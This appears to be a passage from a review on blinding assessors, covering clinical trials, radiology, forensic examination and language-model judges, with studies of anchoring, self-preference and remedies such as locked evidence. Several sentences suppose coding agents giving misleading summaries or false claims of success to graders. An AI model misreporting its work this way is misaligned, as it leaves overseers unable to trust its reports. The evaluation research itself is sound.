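If assessors' expectations were biasing the results, the ratio should fall as the outcome leaves more room for judgment. It rose instead, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, but the intervals were wide. Blinding patients or medical staff made no clear difference either. The researchers, including Hróbjartsson, had not expected these results.

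Their design has the same weakness as comparing old grading logs, because trials with and without blinding differ in other ways. Trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing which group the next patient would join, another safeguard against bias. This difference should have made blinding look more important than it is, but other differences could have hidden its effect. Suppose a strictly run trial with blinded assessors gives an odds ratio of 0.70. In a looser trial of the same treatment, some patients skip it, so blinded assessors would have found 0.80. If that trial instead uses unblinded assessors who exaggerate the benefit and report 0.70, the two results will match even though the second is biased by about 12%.

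Moustgaard and colleagues also often had to infer from a publication whether a trial had blinded its assessors. Random mistakes in this classification would pull the ratio toward 1.

Comparisons within a trial avoid most of this confounding, so they are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's verdict. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and 15 of the 21 in the first review tested surgery or another procedure. An average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be compatible with both results, because their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96.

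Later reviews tend to support an effect, but their estimates of its size and certainty differ. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reports ratios for yes-or-no outcomes of 0.86 within trials, with moderate certainty, and 0.82 between trials, with low certainty. Only one study had adjusted for other differences between trials, and its ratio was 1.04. That study is almost certainly MetaBLIND, because it covered the same number of trials and meta-analyses as MetaBLIND's assessor comparison. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 0.69 for subjective outcomes, with high certainty. Both reviews pool earlier studies, probably many of the same ones, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

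Blinding can also fail. According to *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* (2024), only four placebo-controlled trials of these drugs had tested whether their blinding worked, and side effects revealed the treatment in all four. Similarly, removing a model's name from a submission may not blind a grader that can recognize the model's style.

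### When context helps a diagnosis

The treatment a patient received shouldn't affect how an assessor reads an X-ray of the healed bone, but a radiologist looking for a disease has good reason to want the patient's history. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests both ways. Clinical information improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any study. The improvement was smaller with real patient information than with invented information, which suggests that some of the invented histories were unusually helpful.

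Readers can be less accurate without context. In a 2025 study, *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, experts read the chest X-rays of 75 children, then read them again after receiving limited clinical information. The share of tuberculosis cases they recognized rose from 39% to 50%, and the share of other children they correctly cleared rose from 88% to 97%. Greater suspicion of tuberculosis alone would not explain both gains, because it would have led to more false alarms.

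Knowing a patient's history can also make radiologists more or less suspicious of cancer without making them more accurate. Joann Elmore had 10 radiologists read mammograms from 100 women once with the history and once without, five months apart. Their overall accuracy stayed the same, but an alarming history led them to recommend more follow-up tests for women without cancer, and an unremarkable one led them to recommend fewer for women who had it. The researchers also showed them five of the cases a third time with a deliberately misleading history. On average, four of the 10 radiologists changed their diagnosis to match, though only one changed a biopsy recommendation.

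Even when knowing the patient's history does make test readers more accurate, the patient may not benefit, because the doctor who receives the report usually knows the history already. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that simple comparisons can favor giving readers the history when withholding it would be better. It proposes measuring the combined accuracy of the history and the test.

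Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, the patient's history triples the odds, and the scan by itself would multiply them by four. The correct probability is 57%. If the radiologist already took the history into account when reading the scan, the report multiplies the odds by 12, and a doctor who then counts the history again reaches 80%. A developer could make the same mistake by averaging an earlier score with the verdict of a judge model that had seen that score.

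Shared context also makes assessors agree more, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Neoplasms*, a panel diagnosed 99 skin growths from the specimens alone and then with clinical information, and the number of unanimous diagnoses rose from 36 to 51. The information may have helped the panel reach the right diagnosis, or it may have pushed everyone toward the same diagnosis whether or not it was right.

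### Second opinions without the first one

A colleague's diagnosis differs from a patient's history because it is a conclusion drawn from the same material. In the skin-biopsy trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, most participants said they preferred to see the first diagnosis, but seeing it led some of them away from correct answers. Medical Xpress reported in *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) that the researchers recommend hiding it when the goal is an independent opinion. The case for hiding it is weaker when the goal is the most accurate diagnosis, since the earlier study of 100 biopsies found similar gains whether or not the first diagnosis was hidden.

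In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, earlier research found that blinded readers detect more cancers than unblinded ones but also recall more women for further tests.

An invented example shows why both would rise. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, their errors are unrelated, and the clinic recalls a woman if either reader flags her. If the second reader is blinded, the pair misses 4% of cancers and recalls 9.8% of healthy women. If the second reader instead accepts the first reader's "normal" verdict half the time without looking properly, the pair misses 12% and recalls 7.4%. Deference means the second reader catches fewer cancers, but it also prevents some false alarms.

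Having a third reader settle disagreements can reduce those false alarms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes an analysis of English screening in which double reading with this step found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so finding them may not always have helped the patient. The latest European guidelines no longer recommend blinding the second reader, except in research.

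Clinical trials sometimes add a second assessment by sending local doctors' findings to a central committee. In a stroke-prevention trial with 4,881 patients, this made little difference. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* attributes the result partly to how well the trial had already blinded its local assessors. A committee is most useful when the local assessors know which treatment each patient received.

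Committees can also introduce errors. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (2024) found that committees and local doctors generally produced similar estimates of a treatment's effect. The exception was PARAGON-HF, a drug trial whose result was borderline using the committee's judgments but positive using the local doctors' judgments. The committees mostly reviewed events local doctors had reported, so they could reject false reports but not find missed events. The same problem arises when people check only the responses a model grader has flagged.

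### Linear sequential unmasking

Blinding can't always remove the information that might bias forensic examiners, because they need some of it. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review attributed the error partly to circular reasoning, in which examiners used Mayfield's prints, which they needed for the comparison, to decide what they were seeing in the unclear print.

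Linear sequential unmasking addresses this by controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

1. The examiner receives only the print from the crime scene and marks the features that are clear enough to use.
2. The examiner records those features, and how certain they are, before seeing a suspect's print.
3. A colleague releases the suspect's print, followed by any other relevant information in a fixed order.
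4. The examiner may revise the original findings but has to log each change and the reason for it.

The examiner never receives irrelevant information, such as a confession. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of this procedure that also covers forensic work that doesn't involve comparing two samples. It orders information by its relevance, objectivity and potential to bias the examiner. A pathologist would therefore examine the body before hearing a theory of how the person died. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) applies the same rule to detectives, who should watch the security video before reading eyewitness accounts.

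There is good evidence of the problem this method addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which fingerprint experts often abandoned their own earlier matches after hearing that the match was a known error. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They rated a face as more similar when the software had supposedly given it a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. 74% of participants identified one of the candidates as the criminal, although all were innocent.

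These experiments don't test whether linear sequential unmasking reduces errors. In the pain-rating experiments, giving an early rating seemed to protect people from a later anchor, but holding to an early judgment could also keep an examiner from correcting a mistake.

Many practitioners dislike restrictions on what they can see. Most of the pathologists in the skin-biopsy trial wanted to see the first diagnosis, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider blinding cumbersome, unnecessary or mistaken. They cite a study that found no blinded assessment in 90% of orthopedic trauma trials. Linear sequential unmasking partly meets the objection that experts need context, since the examiner eventually receives everything relevant. But it still requires somebody else to sort the case file, which is difficult in a small laboratory. An examiner could also reasonably object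 that some features of a faint print become recognizable only in comparison with a clear one, and that a rule discouraging revisions could lose real evidence.

### Withholding, delaying and starting again

The word "blinding" can refer to three procedures that solve different problems. One of them, permanent withholding, suits information that has no bearing on the verdict, such as a patient's treatment group or the name of the model that wrote an answer. It can completely remove a cue's influence if the submission doesn't reveal the same information. But somebody has to decide in advance what is irrelevant, and a mistake can reduce accuracy, as it would if a hospital withheld useful patient histories from its radiologists.

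Delayed release suits information that is relevant but could distort how the assessor judges the other evidence. For example, an emergency doctor needs to know about a patient's heart failure, but could list the possible causes of breathlessness before reading the triage note that mentions it. A coding agent's closing summary is similar, because it may direct a grader to the right files or mislead the grader about their contents.

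An assessor can still give in to information that arrives late. The agentic judge that counted 200 new customers in a database had already found the decisive evidence when it deferred to the false expert note. But if it had recorded a verdict before seeing the note, the log would have shown a pass turning into a fail without any new evidence from the database. Researchers have also tried making model judges lock in their evidence before they give a verdict.

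In an independent second assessment, another assessor starts from the original material without seeing the first assessor's verdict. This can expose the first assessor's mistakes, but not those caused by something both assessors saw, such as a misleading summary. A developer can combine all three procedures by hiding the model's name from two graders and showing each grader the agent's summary only after that grader has recorded an initial verdict.

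## Blinding and other remedies tested on language-model graders

Withholding a cue from a language-model judge only requires editing the prompt. The other remedies leave the cue visible, so whether they work depends on how the judge responds to it.

### Hiding names, scores and order

Kapetanovic and colleagues advise developers to leave irrelevant metadata out of the prompt whenever the workflow allows it. They did not test removal separately, but their control condition shows what it would do, because deleting the metadata leaves the same prompt as never including it. GPT-4.1 judged 175 of the 441 compliance messages correctly when every message carried a wrong earlier label, and 215 when none had a label.

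Hiding names and shuffling the order of answers have less predictable effects. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score every answer from 1 to 10. The models scored the answers three times: with names visible and the order shuffled, with names hidden and the order fixed, and with names hidden and the order shuffled. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

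The model whose answers came first in the fixed order scored 0.39 points higher there than after shuffling. The largest drop for a model in a later position was 0.16 points. Each position in the fixed order held the same model's answers every time, so another model in first place might have gained more or less.

With names hidden and the order shuffled, the scores that models received from their peers correlated closely with their accuracy on two benchmarks with answer keys (0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on the math benchmark GSM8K). But Margalit and colleagues did not repeat this check with the names visible, so their experiment shows that blinding changes scores, but not that it makes them more accurate.

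### An anchor in the researchers' own prompt

Developers can only remove cues they know about. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) discovered an anchor in their own judge prompt. They showed nine models silent animations of two triangles and asked what was happening. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. Three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B) scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and the researchers compared the scores with published human averages.

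An audit found that the prompt gave the judges an expected score for each clip, based on the human average. For clips with coaxing or deceit, the expected score was 4 or 5. The researchers were therefore comparing the models with a human average that the judges had already seen.

Zhang and colleagues had the same judges rescore the same descriptions without the expected score. The models' average on those clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31 in one version of the experiment and from 2.33 to 2.25 in another, so the expected score had moved the average only 4–8% of the way toward the human figure of 4.3. Random variation probably explains little of the drop, since the judges ran at temperature zero and had given identical scores in five repeated tests on sample descriptions.

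The study's conclusions did not change. The anchor had made the models look more like people, which worked against the main finding that they attributed less intention than typical adults do. The same mistake would have been more serious in a study that claimed models matched people.

The researchers kept the type of clip and a one-sentence account of what it showed, even though these details might sway a judge. They did so because the human raters in the original research had that information and a judge needs it to assess whether a description fits. Rescoring saved responses this way takes few resources, and other developers could do it whenever they find a suspicious line in a prompt.

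### Proving that the score came first

An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer who claims to have graded blindly really did. Pardasani and Singh propose that the judge's software combine the score with a random secret number and publish a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the two but practically impossible to reverse. The answering model's name is revealed only after the hash is published. The software then publishes the score and the secret number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. If the hash were computed from the score alone, an observer could discover the score early by hashing every possible score and seeing which one matched.

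They built a working version on a test blockchain but did not measure whether it reduced bias. The method proves that nobody changed the score after the official reveal, but not that the judge was blind. A dishonest developer could put the name in the prompt from the start, or run the judge ten times and publish the hash of the most convenient score.

### Why style can still identify the author

Hiding an author's name still leaves its writing habits visible, such as favorite phrases, typical length and use of headings. Margalit and colleagues found that, even with names hidden, most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did on average. They acknowledge that a model might recognize its own style, prefer answers that suit its tastes or be a lenient judge, and their data can't separate these explanations. In the Visa study, too, hiding names closed only about a quarter of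 the gap between models' scores for their own answers and their peers' scores.

A judge can favor its own work without recognizing it. According to one theory that Chae and colleagues discuss, judges prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Hiding the model's name would not affect this preference.

Their own experiment shows that even a submission with no original wording can reveal which model produced it. A simple program that compared each selection of story ingredients with the five most similar ones identified the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the judges showed no overall preference for their own unlabeled selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and severity, so a pattern that a program can detect doesn't necessarily influence a judge.

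Developers can also try to remove stylistic cues from the answers. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked five models for concise plain-text answers, removed names and some stylistic markers, and shuffled the answers separately for each judge. Khan did not run a version with names, so we can't tell from the ranking what the blinding changed.

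Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite every research proposal in a uniform style. The real author then made no detectable difference to the scores, but this is weak evidence that the rewriting helped, because the researchers had deliberately paired proposals that each judge had scored about equally. The false "own" label still raised the overall score, so leaving the label in isn't safe even after rewriting. Rewriting can also introduce errors or hide real weaknesses, which makes it a poor choice when the wording is part of what the judge has to assess.

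### Recording evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure similar to the one that forensic examiners use to record their findings before learning more about a case. A judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note.
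2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and names the better summary or declares a tie.

In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so the judge had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older summarizing program. In one test, they swapped these labels after the first verdict and asked for a second. The table compares the procedure with asking for a verdict directly and with asking the judge to consider the four criteria without locking any notes. Each range covers five small judges: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

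| | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when there were no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised after the labels changed | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a padded summary, points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward a more confident summary, points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Locking the evidence made the judges much less likely to revise their verdicts. Ties can't fully explain this, because judges that only considered the criteria also declared many ties but revised as often as judges that gave a direct verdict.

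However, a judge that always declared a tie would have scored perfectly on every row of the table. Because the summaries were equivalent, the experiment can't show whether locked notes help a judge recognize the better of two unequal ones. The judge also had to score from notes it couldn't change, which made revision difficult and might block a justified correction as effectively as an unjustified one.

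Some of the revisions may have had nothing to do with the labels. Small models often change an answer when asked again, and repeating the request with the same labels would show how often that happened here.

The results for direct verdicts are also hard to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues measured what share of the changes in verdicts went toward the summary that the labels favored:

share = movement toward the favored summary / all movement

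With true labels, which in the researchers' formula always favored the first summary, the share of changed verdicts that moved toward the label was 100% for all five judges. With the labels swapped to favor the second summary, it was about zero. A judge that leaned toward the first-listed summary whenever it saw any labels would produce both results. The researchers say they randomized the order, but their formula still treats the first position as the one favored by the true labels. The measure also doesn't show the size of the effect, since the share would be 100% even if only one verdict in 1,000 changed, as long as it moved toward the label.

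Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. More importantly for blinding, their prompt showed the labels from the start. The judges locked their evidence before scoring but after seeing the labels, which could have influenced what they chose to quote. The experiment did not test the order a forensic examiner would use, which is to record the evidence before seeing the label.

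### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

An instruction is the easiest remedy to add when a developer can't remove the cue. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two with GPT-4.1: a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and a direction to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring. They tried both on the summary about relativity and on the compliance messages. In the table, the score change is the effect of adding a prior score to the prompt, and the last two columns combine the results for the messages that the original classifier had labeled correctly and incorrectly.

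| Instruction | Change in score, one text | Messages correct, no earlier label (of 441) | Messages correct, wrong earlier label (of 441) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 215 | 175 |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | 231 | 187 |
| Warning | −0.46 | 229 | 213 |

Neither instruction reduced the change in score. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but showing one still lowered the verdict. With step-by-step analysis, each additional point of prior score raised the verdict by 0.51 points, up from 0.27 without an instruction. A judge that reasons longer can apparently give the anchor more weight, perhaps because it has more chances to refer to the anchor.

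The warning worked much better on the compliance messages. GPT-4.1 lost 40 correct verdicts to wrong labels without an instruction, 44 with step-by-step analysis and only 16 with the warning. On the 219 messages that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, the warning eliminated the average loss, leaving accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The wrong label still had some influence, because seven correct verdicts changed to match it, but other changes offset them in the average. The confidence interval also allows for a loss of up to 5 points.

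The score result comes from many calls on a single text, so the two tasks may differ less than they appear to in the table. Both instructions also changed the verdicts when there was no cue to ignore. The warning raised the average score for the relativity summary from 4.25 to 4.50 even without metadata. A developer who adds a warning partway through an evaluation could therefore mistake its general effect on leniency for a reduction in bias.

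### Remedies for agentic judges

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had tools to check an agent's work but also received a note contradicting its original verdict:

- A guard instruction warned that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and told the judge to reach its own conclusion.
- A written skill, based on the judge's past runs, told it to verify claims and compare the work with each literal requirement.
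- A checklist made the judge derive the requirements itself and pass the work only if it could cite an observed fact for each one.
- A second pass without tools reviewed every failing verdict and overturned it if the judge had not cited a specific fault.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
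| Written skill | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The guard, a single line of text, prevented more harmful flips than the other remedies. Brown and colleagues emphasize that it also reduced the rate of helpful flips, and by more percentage points. But the judge started with more correct verdicts than wrong ones, so more verdicts could flip harmfully. If the judge is initially right on 75 of 100 attempts, roughly as in the main experiment, the guard prevents about ten harmful flips and between four and five helpful ones.

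The checklist helped little, which makes sense if the judge's main problem was deferring to the note after finding the right evidence. Requiring a citation can't help much when the judge already has the facts and either reinterprets them or cites the expert as evidence too. The second pass reviewed only failing verdicts, so it could not catch bad work that the judge had passed because of a false claim of success.

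Locking the evidence had a much larger effect on the small judges than the checklist had on Sonnet 4.6. Locked notes restrict what the judge can use when it scores, whereas the checklist adds a requirement but still lets the judge fail the work because of the expert's claim. The tasks and models also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers wrote the guard and the skill knowing what kind of note the judge would receive. They accept that a developer who doesn't know which cue to expect would probably get worse results.

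### Asking both ways

Reversing a cue and grading again can cancel the cue's effect without relying on the judge to ignore it. A developer might ask whether a text is toxic and then whether it is non-toxic, show two answers in both orders, or swap the answers' labels. The developer accepts the verdicts if they agree, and otherwise can record a tie or ask a person.

Researchers have mainly used such reversals to detect bias, so there is little evidence about how much they improve the final verdicts. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5 contradicted itself on an average of 5.8% of items when it answered both versions of a question. At that rate, a developer who sent every contradiction to a human reviewer would send about 58 items in 1,000. This would catch many borderline cases but miss any item that the judge got wrong both times.

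Shuffling the order at random requires no additional calls, unlike asking in both orders. It stops one model from benefiting across a whole benchmark from being shown first, but each verdict still depends on the order the judge saw. Even the newest MiniMax judge that Yang and colleagues tested changed about one verdict in seven when the order was reversed. Asking in both orders is safer for a verdict that matters by itself, such as whether to release a particular model.

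Averaging scores under opposite labels cancels their bias only if the labels have opposite effects of equal size. In the story-ingredient experiment, Chae and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points under the "own" label and lowered them by 0.02 under the "other" label. The average would be 0.13 points higher than a score given without labels. For GPT-5.5, it would be 0.18 points lower. These errors would apply equally to every selection, so they would not change one judge's ranking, but they could change whether a submission reached a fixed pass mark.

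### Using several judges

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes but not mistakes that all its members make. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and measured the correlation ρ between its errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means every vote is the same. On 419 difficult comparisons, ρ was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

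They predicted the accuracy of a panel by assuming that each item has its own probability q of a correct vote, and that q varies between items according to

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote. When ρ is high, most items have a q close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets each of them either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, and additional votes change little. If a judge is right 75% of the time, the majority of five votes would be right 90% of the time with unrelated errors, but only 76% of the time with ρ at 0.7. This model predicted the accuracy of real panels to within 2 percentage points, whereas predictions that assumed unrelated errors were typically off by 8 or 9.

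Mixing judges from different developers helped less than it would have if their errors were unrelated. The judges all read the same prompt, so a misleading line in it can affect all of them. Zhang and colleagues used judges from three companies, but every judge's prompt included the expected score. Their panel protected better against judges favoring models from their own family. When they excluded the scores judges gave to those models, the median score for each type of clip stayed the same, although a median on a six-point scale could miss a small bias.

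Letting judges debate one another produced larger apparent gains. Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 judge by up to 32 percentage points by pairing it with a stronger one, but a developer with access to the stronger judge could simply have used that instead. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%. Some of the gains may also come from fixing formatting errors, because the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict.

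### Whether to hide context or teach judges to weigh it

Kapetanovic and colleagues favor removing irrelevant metadata. Brown and colleagues argue that hiding earlier opinions throws away useful information, and that developers should instead teach judges to weigh it. The two groups disagree partly because they studied different kinds of information. A reviewer's note can sometimes improve a verdict in a way that a random prior score can't.

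The choice depends on how often the notes are right. Let a be the judge's accuracy without a note and q the accuracy of the notes. Let f and h be the rates of harmful and helpful flips when a note contradicts the judge. If the judge's errors and the notes' errors are unrelated, and a note that agrees with the judge has no effect, then

change in accuracy from showing notes = (1 − a)·q·h − a·(1 − q)·f

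The table applies this to a judge that is right 75% of the time, with Sonnet 4.6's flip rates for an expert's note.

| Notes that are right | Notes hidden | Notes shown | Notes shown with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| 60% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 75.3% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Hiding the notes is best when they are unreliable, and showing them begins to help when they are right about 64% of the time. This threshold is below the judge's own accuracy because the judge is more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a correct one. The guard is the best of the three options only when the notes are right roughly 56% to 68% of the time.

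The last row supports the complaint that judges weigh notes badly. The reviewer is right 90% of the time, yet a judge that sees the notes is right only 80.4% of the time. A developer who knew how accurate both were could keep the judge blind and still use the notes by combining the two opinions afterward. When the two disagreed, the odds would be three to one in the reviewer's favor (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75), so the developer should follow the reviewer.

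Combining opinions in this way requires a labeled sample, and the result will be too confident if the judge and reviewer make the same mistakes. The judge also loses the benefit of using the note to decide where to look. However, Brown and colleagues attribute only a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. They attribute another 38% to the judge rereading evidence it already had, and 29% to it simply adopting a note that happened to be right.

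Rewording the note might preserve the first kind of benefit and lose the last. For example, "An expert found that the agent left requirements unmet" could become "check whether the agent met every requirement". A request like this influenced Sonnet 4.6 much less than an assertion did, but it is unknown whether it makes a judge more accurate. For now, there is a much stronger case for hiding random scores, model names and attempt numbers than for hiding a competent reviewer's specific objection.

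### A grading sequence

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but a lightweight automated filter has flagged the work as incomplete. A developer could combine the remedies as follows.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove the model's name, attempt number, earlier scores and the filter's flag from the prompt. | Tested. Scores and verdicts change when these cues are absent, and removing wrong labels improved accuracy on the compliance messages. |
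| 2. Give the task, the code and testing tools to two judges from different developers, in separate sessions. Hold back the agent's summary. | Partly tested. Tools improve accuracy, but mixed panels share many errors. The effect of holding back the summary temporarily is untested. |
| 3. Have each judge record its evidence for every requirement, then score from that record. | Tested on five small models that compared summaries, with the labels already visible. |
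| 4. Save each judge's verdict in a log that nobody can alter. | Built, but not tested for its effect on bias. |
| 5. Release the agent's summary, and reword the filter's flag as a request to check. Let the judges run more tests and revise their verdicts. | Untested as a remedy. A request moves a judge less than an assertion does. |
| 6. Send the case to a person if the judges disagree or if one changes its verdict without new evidence. | Untested. |

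At step 5, the filter's request might lead a judge to try an empty input file, which crashes the program. The judge would then have good reason to change its verdict from pass to fail, and the log would contain the failed test. If the other judge also switched to fail but ran no new test and cited only the flag, a person would need to review that change.
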